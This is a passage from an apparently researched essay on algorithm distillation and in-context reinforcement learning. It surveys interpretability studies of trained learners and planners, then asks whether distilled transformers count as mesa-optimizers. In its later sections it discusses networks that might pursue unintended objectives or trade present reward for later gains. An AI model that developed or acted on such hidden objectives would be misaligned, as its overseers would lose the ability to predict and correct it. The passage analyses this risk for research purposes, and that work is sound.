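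The networks in these studies were given more help than an algorithm distillation model gets. Their input was arranged in columns, and they were trained directly on quantities the algorithm computes, which were estimates of value or, for Liang and Lai, the new parameters after an update. An algorithm distillation model receives a plain sequence and learns only to predict actions, so any simple rule that predicts them well will also have a low loss. The studies show that gradient descent can find a reinforcement learning algorithm, at least when varied tasks leave no easy alternative, but Dark Room does have an easy alternative.

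### The precedent of in-context regression

Researchers had earlier asked similar questions about regression, where a transformer sees pairs of x and y and predicts y for a new x. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx)

Linear attention computes this if the xᵢ are the keys, the yᵢ are the values and x is the query. A single attention layer can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that trained transformers do this.

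Liang and Lai consider the question fairly completely answered for supervised learning. They say trained transformers can implement variants of gradient descent as well as closed-form least squares, which calculates the best regression weights directly. Proofs that follow training from start to finish exist only for special cases. Experiments on regression also don't show how a large language model uses the examples in its prompt.

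TD moves the estimate for one state towards a target that includes the estimate for the next state, but the update doesn't account for how changing w also changes the target. TD therefore isn't gradient descent, although the formulas look alike, so Wang, Blaser and colleagues couldn't simply reuse the proofs from regression.

### Distilling three known algorithms

Wu and colleagues tested whether a network trained on actions alone can learn to follow a known algorithm. They trained six-layer transformers to predict the actions of three teachers, on tasks small enough that they could calculate everything each teacher did.

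The first teacher was a Bayesian planner. Its task has four possible answers, one of them correct, and six tools that give noisy clues but carry a penalty for use. The planner is given the reliability of each tool. It uses these reliabilities and the clues so far to calculate the probability of each answer. It then calculates the value of every possible way of continuing, and either calls another tool or answers. Training tasks allowed up to four tool calls, and the longer test tasks allowed five to eight.

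The UCB teacher played bandits with four machines, for at most 16 pulls in training and 32 in the longer tests. The third teacher used Q-learning in random environments with five states and three actions. It kept a table with one value for each of the 15 state-action pairs, updated it with a step size of 0.2 and a discount of 0.9, and chose an action at random 10% of the time. Its training records contained at most 16 steps, and its records for the longer tests contained 32.

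The transformers had no access to their teachers' internal states. After training, Wu and colleagues froze each transformer and fitted a linear decoder, which estimates the teacher's state as a weighted sum of the network's activations. For Q-learning, that state is the table of values. They also checked the updates by applying the teacher's update rule to the state decoded before a step and comparing the result with the state decoded after it. Errors in both tests are scaled so that 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average.

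The table shows the results, with those for untrained transformers in brackets. Lower is better throughout.

| Teacher | Distance from teacher's actions | Error in decoded state | Error in decoded update | Distance from actions on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planning | 0.018 (0.760) | 0.013 (1.000) | 0.019 (0.691) | 0.031 (0.732) |
| UCB | 0.009 (0.490) | 0.006 (1.000) | 0.008 (0.308) | 0.019 (0.481) |
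| Q-learning | 0.016 (0.408) | 0.011 (0.895) | 0.017 (0.216) | 0.067 (0.490) |

The action columns show total variation distance, averaged over histories. For Q-learning, a model would score roughly 0.016 if it copied the teacher perfectly on 98 out of 100 histories and was confident in the wrong action on the other two. The distance on the longer records is equivalent to being wrong on about seven out of 100.

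When the trained transformers acted on their own, their average return was within 0.006 of the planner's and 0.008 of the Q-learner's. For untrained transformers, the gaps were 0.533 and 0.035. The untrained gap to the Q-learner is small, probably because Q-learning can't learn much in so few steps. Return alone is therefore a weak test of whether the network had learned Q-learning, and the comparisons of actions and states are much more informative.

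A decoder can sometimes find patterns that have little to do with what the network has learned, so Wu and colleagues ran two checks. When they swapped the results of actions between histories, the errors in the decoded states rose to between 0.74 and 1.15. The rise was smallest for UCB because the number of pulls can still be counted from the actions alone. When they paired the network's activations with the wrong teacher states, the errors were about 1, as expected from guessing.

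All three models copied their teachers less accurately on longer tasks. The distance between model and teacher grew by 0.013 for planning and 0.010 for UCB, but by 0.051 for Q-learning, and the Q-learning model degraded most in all five training runs. Wu and colleagues had expected this from their theory, because Q-learning's updates depend on one another, while the other two learners can add up their evidence in any order. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three tasks also differ in other ways.

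The number of layers also suggests that these transformers did not use the general construction, which would use about 16 layers for 16 Q-learning updates. They had only six. But with 15 entries in the table and at most 16 steps, few updates depend on a long series of earlier ones, so a network could do well with a shallower calculation that handles short series correctly. Longer series are more common in 32 steps, which may be why the copy became less accurate.

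These experiments were also more favourable to learning an algorithm than DeepMind's navigation experiments. The records contained everything the teacher used to choose its actions, so an ideal predictor would have been the teacher's own algorithm. The random environments had no single hidden goal, and a model could hardly have matched Q-learning so closely by returning to wherever it last found a reward. Under these conditions, training on actions can produce a transformer that behaves like a reinforcement learning algorithm and holds that algorithm's changing estimates in its activations.

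It is less clear that the transformer uses those estimates as its teacher does. A decoder can extract information that the network does not use, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not identify a unique internal algorithm. Stronger evidence would come from changing the estimates inside the network and checking whether its actions change as Q-learning predicts.

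## What has been found inside trained in-context reinforcement learners?

Wu and colleagues decoded changing estimates from transformers that had learned to copy UCB and Q-learning. Nobody appears to have published a circuit-level or decoding study of transformers distilled from navigating agents, such as the ones DeepMind trained. The most direct evidence about these transformers is a set of attention maps in an appendix to the original algorithm distillation paper.

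Laskin and colleagues mapped the attention of five transformers, trained from different random starting points in an environment with 50-step episodes. They recorded attention after 200 steps on a new task, when the context had just filled with four episodes, and again after 1,900 steps. When predicting an action, the transformers attended to steps from several of the episodes in their context.

All three readings predict this, because each relies on earlier episodes. Laskin and colleagues marked the rewards on the maps but did not report how much attention went to them. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because after the first layer the vector at each position contains information from other positions. A transformer that attends to an empty square may be retrieving information that came from elsewhere in the context.

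In *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, an undated project proposal, Víctor Levoso Fernández planned to reproduce the DeepMind set-up on toy tasks and find out whether the models "actually learn to do RL in context or something simpler". He also wanted to test Marks's suggestion that the model explores by imitating an incompetent agent, and to see whether the answer changes with model size and the number of tasks. He thought the project was feasible because the original transformers had only four layers, but no results from it seem to have appeared. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* gives some support to his view that the project was feasible. It analyses how a small Decision Transformer simulates agents in a grid world and presents this as evidence that such models are open to circuit analysis.

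### Finding a goal without coordinates

The most detailed study of a close relative of algorithm distillation is *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025), which examines decision-pretrained transformers. These models learn to predict the best action from a supplied sample of experience. Each model in the study had three layers and represented each input item as 512 numbers.

Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. Unlike in Dark Room, the agent does not receive its coordinates. It sees each square as a list of ten random numbers, which are similar for neighbouring squares and change with every new task. A transformer therefore can't tell where it is from a single observation. It has to work out the layout from a record of another agent's wandering, which was up to 200 steps long in training.

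The second environment was a maze shaped like a family tree, with seven levels and up to 127 junctions. From each junction, the agent could move to the parent, left child or right child, or stay. The reward was at the end of one branch. The training mazes had randomly missing branches. Fang and Rajan tested on the complete tree, which they had kept out of the training data.

Each step of experience enters the transformer as one memory token, a vector that combines the starting state, the action, the next state and the reward. The last token is a query token containing the agent's current state. Memory tokens can't attend to the query token, so the network processes them without using the current state.

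In the grid, the transformers needed only one reward in the context to earn nearly the maximum return, even when they started at least six steps from the goal. Q-learning agents did worse, although Fang and Rajan let them train on the same experience until they stopped improving. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the transformers still took a shortest route in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. These routes often crossed squares that were not in the record, so the transformers can't have been simply retracing recorded steps.

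To find out what information about the layout the network encoded, Fang and Rajan fitted linear decoders to its activations in about 540 tasks and tested the decoders on 60 others. By the second layer, a decoder could read the agent's position from the query token with a total error across both coordinates of less than one square. It could also read the angle from the agent to the goal. Both were also present in the memory tokens.

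The decoders worked on new tasks with new observations, so the network must arrange its activations in much the same way each time. A direct comparison confirmed this, showing that the same square in different grids produced increasingly similar activations as the context grew. Removing all the rewards from the context hardly changed the arrangement, so the network seems to build its map from the moves alone and then locate the goal on it.

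### Looking for values and planned routes

A temporal-difference learner would estimate the value of its current state. In these tasks, the true value under the best policy is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, the value five steps from the goal is about 0.33.

In the grid, decoders could predict this quantity quite accurately. But they did better when Fang and Rajan replaced the number of steps with the straight-line distance, which isn't what matters to an agent that can't move diagonally. Fang and Rajan concluded that the decoders were detecting the network's map rather than a value. This is only modest evidence, because the two distances are closely related in such a small grid.

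The tree maze gives clearer results. Decoders recovered values computed with γ = 0.4 well, but those values are close to zero a few steps from the goal. Values computed with γ = 0.8 would give the agent a useful signal over longer distances, but the decoders explained at most 53% of their variation. The main text puts the useful range at two to three steps from the reward, and the appendix puts it at one to two. A journey in this maze can take twelve steps, so the agent couldn't find its way by moving towards higher values.

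The other familiar possibility is that the network plans a route using a model of the environment. To do this when choosing an action, it has to use the states between its current position and the goal. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of this in two ways.

The first was integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to an output. It compares the real input x with a neutral input x′ and gives part i the score

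(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x)

Here F is the output of interest, the network's score for the best action. The neutral input was the same experience with the recorded actions blanked out. In both environments, memory tokens near the agent's position and near the goal had high scores, while those in between had scores at or near zero.

However, this method gives a score of zero to any part of the input that is the same in x and x′, and only the actions differed. The scores therefore would not reveal whether a network plans from the order of the recorded states and ignores the recorded actions, which it could do.

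The second test, attention ablation, doesn't have this problem. Fang and Rajan chose a state, stopped the query token from attending to any memory token that involved that state, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the network's loss. Blocking the intermediate states made no difference in either environment. In the grid, blocking was harmful only in the second layer, and only for states near the agent or the goal.

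### Two methods that fit their mazes

For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the network first joins neighbouring steps into a map, then calculates the angle from the agent to the goal, and finally moves in roughly that direction. For example, if the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 3), the angle is about 34 degrees above the horizontal, so the agent moves right. Memory tokens mostly attended to others from nearby squares in the first layer and attended more widely in the second, which fits a map built from local pieces. The angle also becomes readable in the second layer, and blocking the agent's or the goal's surroundings there does harm, so the network probably compares the two positions in that layer.

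This method is very close to the goal-copying rule, apart from a map-building stage that an agent in Dark Room wouldn't need. The study shows that training can produce such a method even when the task makes it harder, but not that DeepMind's transformers worked this way.

The tree maze has a different shortcut. Of the complete tree's 127 junctions, only the six on the path from the root down to the goal require a left or right turn. At the goal, the best action is to stay, and at the other 120 junctions it is to go to the parent. An agent can therefore climb until it reaches the path and then follow it down.

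Fang and Rajan think the network marks the memory tokens on this path in advance, working backwards from the goal to the root. Before acting, it checks whether any marked token involves the current junction. If one does, the network takes the turn from that token. Otherwise it goes to the parent.

Several tests support this account. Decoders could tell from a memory token whether its step was on the path, and their accuracy improved later for steps at intermediate distances from the goal than for steps close to it. When the researchers forced the query token in the last layer to attend only to memory tokens involving the current junction, the output didn't change. It also didn't change when they narrowed these to tokens on the path, whichever direction the recorded agent had been moving. The network did worse when they kept only tokens off the path. When the context contained no reward, the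 network went to the parent by default.

Decoders could also read the turn that would undo each recorded upward move. This seems useful because a memory token can't contain information from later steps, so the network can't mark a step that the agent took before it first found the reward. But an agent at the end of a branch can leave only by climbing back along the path. Those steps come after the reward, and reversing them gives the way down. This would also explain why ordinary Q-learning kept up with the transformer at junctions visited before a reward but fell behind at those visited only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value back along recorded moves, and if the agent has only walked away from the goal, the record has no moves towards it.

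### Is work done in advance a form of search?

Fang and Rajan place both methods outside the usual categories of value-based learning and model-based planning. However, their tests look for planning at the moment of choice. The memory tokens could do the planning among themselves before the query token reads the result, just as a navigation program can calculate the best turn at every junction before a trip and look up each one on the way. Blocking the query token's access to the intermediate states would not disrupt that earlier planning.

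In the tree maze, the network does seem to trace a path backwards from the goal, which is how some planning programs search. But each junction has only one parent, so there is only one path from the goal to the root and the network has no alternatives to compare. The grid has no internal walls, so the direction to the goal is always a good guide, and the network can calculate that angle without comparing routes. The absence of search may therefore reflect the tasks more than the abilities of the transformer. Training on a maze with loops and dead ends would favor a network that compares routes.

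The findings also may not apply directly to algorithm distillation. A decision-pretrained transformer learns from correct answers, so it never has to predict how a learner gradually improves. In this study, all its experience also came from a random explorer, so it did not have to search for the goal itself. Fang and Rajan trained ten networks per environment, five random starts at each of two dropout settings, and analysed the one with the best validation performance. Other networks may have learned different methods, although a six-layer version for the tree maze gave a similar pattern of integrated gradients.

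Even so, storing partial results could help a distilled model too. Ma and colleagues added a compressed memory to a model, which then needed a much shorter context to reach the same final performance as standard algorithm distillation. Evidently, a short summary can hold what the model needs from its past. That summary might contain the position of a goal, a set of probabilities or a table of values, and we can't determine which from performance alone.

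### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Other trained networks do appear to compare routes internally. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so thinking ahead helps avoid a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

The networks in these studies are Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs), recurrent networks whose hidden state has a small vector for every square of the board. Before each move, a DRC runs its three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in sequence, and it keeps its hidden state for the next move. Researchers train it with ordinary reinforcement learning and do not give it a planning program.

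Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes (also called linear decoders) to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

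To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the choice was where to walk, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% when the choice was where to push a box.

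Random vectors of similar size also worked in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels, so disturbing the short route seems to be enough sometimes. But the vectors from the trained probes worked much more often, and with them in place, the probes also decoded a new plan along the longer route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism behind such plans in a network of the same design. A channel is one of the numbers that the hidden state holds for every square. Many channels have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". The researchers identified 59 of these, called path channels, and 37 others. When they erased the values that the path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 others reduced it by 10.5%,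 while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Some weights start short path segments at boxes and targets. Others extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activations, which spread back along the segment and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes from a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers set the weights between two competing directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

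Taufeeque and colleagues could also use this account to predict how changing the weights would affect the agent. The network had trained on ten-by-ten boards, where paths are short. Multiplying the path-lengthening weights by 1.4 helped it keep longer paths intact, and it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but they found the same main components in four others.

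This is much stronger evidence of internal planning than anyone has for an in-context reinforcement learner, but it addresses a somewhat different question. The Sokoban network sees the whole board and doesn't have to discover a hidden goal from rewards. The rules never change, so training can build them into the weights. The architecture also suits planning, because each square of the board has its own place in the hidden state and the network can keep refining a plan over several moves by passing its top layer's results back to the lower ones. A transformer can't pass results back in this way.

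### Chess moves and reward errors

A network can plan ahead without being recurrent. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, using probes and activation patching. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to measure how the output changes. According to the summary in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), the network encodes the best move several turns ahead, and in certain positions its output depends on that information. Bush and colleagues describe this as evidence of look-ahead and note that the study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. A network could represent a likely continuation of the game without comparing it with alternatives.

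Neither the chess network nor the Sokoban network learns from rewards in its context. The most relevant result on that kind of learning comes from a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems as text. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features closely matched temporal-difference errors. Intervening on those features also changed the model's calculation of errors and action values.

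Llama, like a distilled transformer, had learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. Learning to predict can therefore produce quantities that look like those of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the network can use them. But Llama is tens of thousands of times larger than DeepMind's transformers and had trained on a huge variety of text, which favored general methods much more than recordings from one small room would.

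### When decoding and ablation mislead

A network may not use the information that a decoder finds in it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a game between X and O. A decoder could always tell whose turn it was, but adding the corresponding direction to the activations never made a model play the other side's move, at any layer or strength. Very large random changes did disrupt the output, so the intervention was reaching the computation.

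Even when a network does use a plan, a probe may locate it imprecisely. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time. When they tried to change the agent's own movements, editing the path channels worked in 53% of cases and using the probes worked in 21%. For box movements, the rates were 86% and 83%.

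These results make the map in Fang and Rajan's transformers less certain than the decoding figures suggest. The position and angle are clearly present, and the attention ablations show that the second layer needs information from near the agent and the goal. But Fang and Rajan did not change the decoded angle and check whether the agent turned. Their evidence for the marked path in the tree maze is better, since they showed that the marked tokens, unlike the unmarked ones, are enough for the right decision.

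Ablation has the opposite weakness, because a network that uses some information may still work after losing one copy of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. The researchers paired runs that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, so that the correct action also differed, and copied activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but patching all the layers together always did. In 144 control cases where the correct action stayed the same, patching never changed the model's action.

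The single-layer results alone could have suggested that the model ignored its own position and the goal's. Fang and Rajan also blocked attention one layer at a time when they tested the intermediate states. If two layers of their network can both read those states, blocking only one might do no harm. The ablations therefore don't rule out that the network plans a route when it acts. Fang and Rajan's conclusion that it doesn't is still plausible, since the sufficiency tests in the tree maze also support it.

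The same behaviour can also have different mechanisms in different networks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to find where language models prepare the rhyme for the next line of a couplet. In Gemma-3-27B, the position where intervening could change the rhyme shifted from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed at the last word, and intervening at the line break had almost no effect. If three language models can differ like this, finding a map in a decision-pretrained transformer is weak evidence that an algorithm distillation model has one.

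Researchers can do better when they can follow a computation from beginning to end. Liang and Lai could check their networks directly because they had worked out beforehand which weights to expect. Gibson and colleagues had no such prediction for the transformers they trained on random sequences, but they traced the generalising circuit from input to output and found a version of the induction head that tallies all earlier matches instead of copying one. For a distilled transformer, an equally complete account would have to follow a reward from the step where it enters the context to the next action it changes.

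## Does a distilled learner count as a mesa-optimizer, and what follows for safety?

Even if someone traced how a reward changes a distilled transformer's next action, they would still have to decide whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. To qualify, it must search internally for options that score high on an objective it represents. Some candidate mechanisms meet this standard much better than others, and the one that fits the wording best is among the least worrying.

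### Four mechanisms and one definition

A network that follows the goal-copying rule isn't a mesa-optimizer, because it looks up where it last received a reward and goes there without comparing that location with any others. Like the bottle cap, it behaves as it does because of an earlier selection process, which for the network was training.

Task inference is harder to classify. In Dark Room, a network could hold a probability for each of the 81 goals and head for the most likely one. It would then be choosing among options by score, but the score would measure how well each goal fits the evidence, not how good it would be to go there. If the network instead averages over the goals, as the ideal predictor does, it doesn't select one. The Bayesian planner that Wu and colleagues used as a teacher is an optimizer on any reading, since it calculates the value of every way of continuing before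 it acts. A transformer trained to copy that planner might not be one, because it could learn directly which action goes with which probabilities.

Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through a model's parameter settings and improve them by some objective. A transformer whose layers perform temporal-difference updates would seem to qualify too, but it isn't obvious what its objective would be. In the earlier example, state A leads to state B, and B ends the episode. Raising the estimate for B by 1 raises the target for A by 0.9, while raising the estimate for A has no effect on the update for B. If both updates followed the gradient of a single function, these effects would be equal. Temporal-difference learning therefore reaches good estimates without following the gradient of any objective function. Even if we treat accuracy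 as its objective, a network that only estimates values isn't seeking reward, though it could start to once it uses the estimates to choose actions.

UCB does choose actions, and it meets the definition to the letter. In the version that Ma and colleagues used, the algorithm pulls each machine once and then always picks the machine with the highest value of

μ̂ₐ + 1/√Nₐ

where μ̂ₐ is the average payout of machine a so far and Nₐ is its number of pulls. A machine that has paid out in 15 of 25 pulls scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. One that has paid out in 2 of 4 scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so UCB prefers it. With ten machines, there are ten options, a score for each, and a rule that takes the highest. A transformer that computed these scores and compared them would contain both a search and an explicit objective.

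On that reading, though, an image classifier that scores each label and outputs the highest would also be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers generally aren't. They also write that a DQN agent good at chess would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search, and that this would make it a mesa-optimizer. Since a DQN agent already picks the action with the highest estimated value, they can't have meant that picking the best of a short list is enough. They measure optimization power by the number of times a process halves its set of candidates. Choosing one machine from ten takes about 3.3 halvings, while choosing one 20-step sequence of moves in Dark Room from all 5²⁰ takes about 46.

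### Search, control and learning

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that the definition leaves out a kind of optimization he calls control. A selection process, such as a chess program, can generate and evaluate many candidates before it commits to one. A control process, such as a thermostat, has only one course of events to steer and may contain no explicit objective, in which case an observer has to infer one. Demski finds both ideas useful and doesn't want to reserve the word "optimization" for selection.

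In trained networks, the distinction is between mesa-search and mesa-control. A goal-copying network would be a mesa-controller. In 2020 Demski thought mesa-controllers sounded less concerning, because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world. But he saw networks that learn a reinforcement learning algorithm as a significant counterexample, since they could adapt to new situations and produce novel behaviour. One commenter replied that most reinforcement learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model, and that Demski was underestimating "deep thermostats". In the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, another reader doubted that the distinction meant much, arguing that a system built only from control might approximate search quite well, just as well-tuned linear estimates can often stand in for calculus.

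Demski also considered the term "mesa-learner", which is closer to what people claim for algorithm distillation. He wanted to reserve it for networks with a general-purpose learning algorithm rather than a very good model of their training data, but his own example shows that the line is hard to draw. A weather predictor that has learned that rain tends to persist will expect more rain after one wet day, which already looks a little like learning from a single example. If wet spells follow many different patterns in the training data, the predictor has to work out the current pattern from recent days. With enough patterns, it becomes easier to learn a general way of adapting than to store every pattern. A commenter described the difference as one of degree, like that between warm and hot water.

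Some people use the term more narrowly, to mean general-purpose search, a procedure that takes in any objective and returns something that scores highly on it. UCB doesn't qualify, because it can't take in a new objective. Others use the term more broadly. Adam Scholl, who wrote the Botvinick post, joked that he had become a "search panpsychist" who sees search in all sorts of things. Rohin Shah replied that on such a view, any generally intelligent policy trained by deep reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could change how likely that is.

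Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers in terms of search, but they write in a footnote that their ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. For safety, then, what a distilled network pursues and how competently it does so matter more than whether it performs search.

### An optimizer in the training data

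Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. A meta-optimizer is a system whose task is itself optimization, such as tuning another network's training, so we should expect it to optimize. Mesa-optimization can happen in any task where internal optimization helps. They drew the distinction because they were worried that a system could contain a powerful optimization process that its programmers didn't intend, aimed at an objective they didn't choose.

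On one view, algorithm distillation counts as meta-optimization because the network was meant to learn to improve policies. Laskin and colleagues set out to distill reinforcement learning algorithms, so they trained on data that showed policies improving and made the context long enough to capture that improvement.

The opposite view is that the network is a mesa-optimizer if it improves policies internally. The loss favours only accurate predictions of the next action, so the network would have learned to improve policies because this helps it predict. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated something similar when they discussed systems that model people. People often optimize, so predicting them probably involves reasoning about optimization, and a network might reuse the same computation to do its own optimizing. In algorithm distillation, the network predicts the source algorithm instead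 of a person.

Algorithm distillation can count as both meta-learning and mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues describe the earlier reward-trained networks as attempts to do meta-learning by making use of mesa-optimization, and algorithm distillation fits that description. The model is trained only to predict, but the researchers chose data for which an internal learner would be useful, so the result is weak evidence about whether optimization arises where nobody is trying to produce it. The models trained on expert actions with fading noise come somewhat closer to that case, since neither their loss nor their data contains a learner. If one of them searched internally, it couldn't have copied the search from a learning algorithm. But these models could predict their data well by inferring the task, so there is no particular reason to expect them to search.

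### What narrow tasks select for

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of internal optimization gives a rough prediction for the grids. In the model, building more optimization into the network is worthwhile until f′(x) = N, where N is the number of variants of the environment and f(x) is the amount of optimization needed during training to produce a network that applies x bits of its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that f(x) = 100(2ˣ − 1), so that each further bit requires twice as much as the one before. The best x is then about log₂(N/69), and doubling N adds one bit. This gives 0.2 bits for Dark Room's 81 goals and, if the training budget is large enough, 6.6 bits for Key-to-Door's 6,561 pairs.

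Even these figures are too high, because the model leaves out the overlap between routes to different goals. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into variants at several levels. If walking to a given square counts as a single skill, N is effectively 1 and the best x in this example is zero. They also assume that the optimization power needed to build an optimizer hardly depends on N, which seems reasonable for a very general method but less so for one fitted to a single room.

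The model also leaves out the main difficulty in Dark Room. It concerns how the work of finding a good policy should be split between training and the network, and it assumes the network can tell which variant it is in. In Dark Room, the agent doesn't know where the goal is and has to learn this from rewards and empty squares, which internal search can't replace.

Another argument in the same paper doesn't depend on variety. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of turns through one huge maze may take more bits than a program that solves mazes, so training on that single maze could in principle produce a general maze solver. The open grids don't have a complicated policy to compress, because walking straight to a known square is already simple.

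Hubinger and colleagues expect limited computing time to make search less likely and memory to make it more likely, since a network with memory can save intermediate results. A four-layer transformer has very little computing time per action, but its memory is better than they foresaw. In 2019 they called a network that stores state across episodes "completely hypothetical", although RL² had already carried its hidden state from one episode to the next. A context of several episodes serves the same purpose. This suggests that mesa-optimization is unlikely in the grid tasks and would become more likely if the transformer were trained on recordings from many kinds of task with complicated solutions.

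### Reward as a goal and reward as evidence

If a distilled transformer did search, it is unclear what it would be searching for. RL² training adjusts the network's weights to increase reward, so reward is the base objective. In algorithm distillation, the base objective is accurate prediction, and reward is only part of the input.

A reward seeker would try to get more reward, while an imitator would use the rewards it sees as evidence about the recorded agent. A run of high rewards suggests an agent late in its training, which will probably act well again, so both would keep returning to a rewarding square. Because the source algorithm comes close to maximising reward, an observer would infer much the same objective from the behaviour of either.

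An imitator of the source algorithm and a reward seeker would behave differently where that algorithm falls short. Suppose a nearby square gives half a point per step, a distant one gives a full point, and the recorded agents usually settle for the nearby one. An imitator would do the same, while a reward seeker with enough time left would have a reason to keep looking. The few relevant results weakly favour imitation. Poor source algorithms seem to limit the models distilled from them, and the models that outperformed noisy demonstrators may have done so only by predicting the most common moves.

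Changes in a task could also distinguish the two. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* suggests that a model trained on histories of unchanging tasks may learn to keep relying on behaviour that earned high returns in the past. Histories in which the task or reward changes may instead teach it to adapt. The survey therefore warns against removing too many low-scoring steps from the training histories, since those steps may show when old experience no longer applies. If this is right, even a model that stops doing something that no longer earns reward may be reproducing a response from its training histories.

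A faithful copy of UCB has an exact objective, average payout plus bonus, which differs slightly from reward. It would pick the machine with the highest sum, which is why it would choose the one with the lower average in the example above. The bonus leads to more reward in the long run, but the network can use the formula without representing that fact.

Some safety worries concern networks that give up reward now to gain more later. Training RL² on total reward encouraged this behaviour. The distillation loss scores each prediction separately against a recorded history, so it doesn't reinforce actions for their later effects. A distilled model explores because the agents it predicts explore. It could still learn far-sighted behaviour if the recordings contained any.

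### How surprising is a network that learns?

The debate over what such networks show predates algorithm distillation. In a 2020 post, Scholl reported that Matt Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, believed a second learning algorithm emerges under three conditions: the system has memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and its inputs come from a series of related tasks. Scholl found this alarming and took it as tentative evidence of a strong tendency towards mesa-optimization.

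Shah thought this was an overreaction. He argued that a good policy for such tasks has to depend on its history, so anyone who expects reinforcement learning to find good policies should expect this result too. He was happy to call the result a learning algorithm, but he thought the experiments gave almost no evidence of "mesa-optimization" if the term means that the weights encode a search. If it means adapting without gradient descent, he thought any intelligent system trained this way would do it. Evan Hubinger agreed that the results weren't really evidence of mesa-optimization.

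Scholl replied that the researchers themselves had been surprised, although nearly all of them had published on machine learning. He also found it hard to imagine how the maze-solving network that Duan and colleagues trained could find exits so quickly without something like search. He was puzzled that Hubinger's own paper had described this work as the closest existing research had come to mesa-optimizers.

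The last point doesn't contradict Shah, because a network can be the best available candidate even if its mechanism is unknown. Later findings have weakened the maze argument, because the transformers Fang and Rajan studied appear to find goals by following a direction or a path marked in advance, without comparing routes when they act.

Shah's reasoning also applies to algorithm distillation if we replace reward with prediction. The best predictor of a learning agent has to use the agent's past rewards, so a well-trained predictor will appear to learn. It was less certain that gradient descent would find such a predictor from a few thousand histories, or that the predictor would work for new goals. The experiments answered those questions, and the trouble Zisman and colleagues had reproducing the effect suggests that success wasn't guaranteed.

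Readers of the DeepMind paper had a similar disagreement in a 2022 forum discussion. One commenter saw more evidence that generative models can contain agents, at least if they learn from recordings of agents, but no new evidence that a model trained to be a useful tool will suddenly develop an agent inside. Another called the transformer a proof of concept for a powerful mesa-optimizer and a sign that current architectures could easily end up with the wrong objective. The first reading fits the experiments better, since all the recordings came from agents and nobody tested what the transformer's objective was.

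Calling the model a simulator doesn't settle whether it optimizes. In 2020 Demski discussed the related question of whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a mesa-optimizer. A commenter pointed out that a circuit that simulates a searching agent is itself searching. Demski had assumed that the smallest circuit would store the results of the search instead, but he considered a circuit with the same policy "exactly as concerning" whether it searched or used stored results.

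### Can frozen weights imitate a long education?

How much a distilled learner matters also depends on how far it could get without changing its weights. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2026 that it couldn't get very far. He imagines training a transformer on a recording of a deep Q-network learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer then plays another ten million moves with its weights frozen. The real Q-network might keep improving over those moves until it played far better than anything in the recording, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not.

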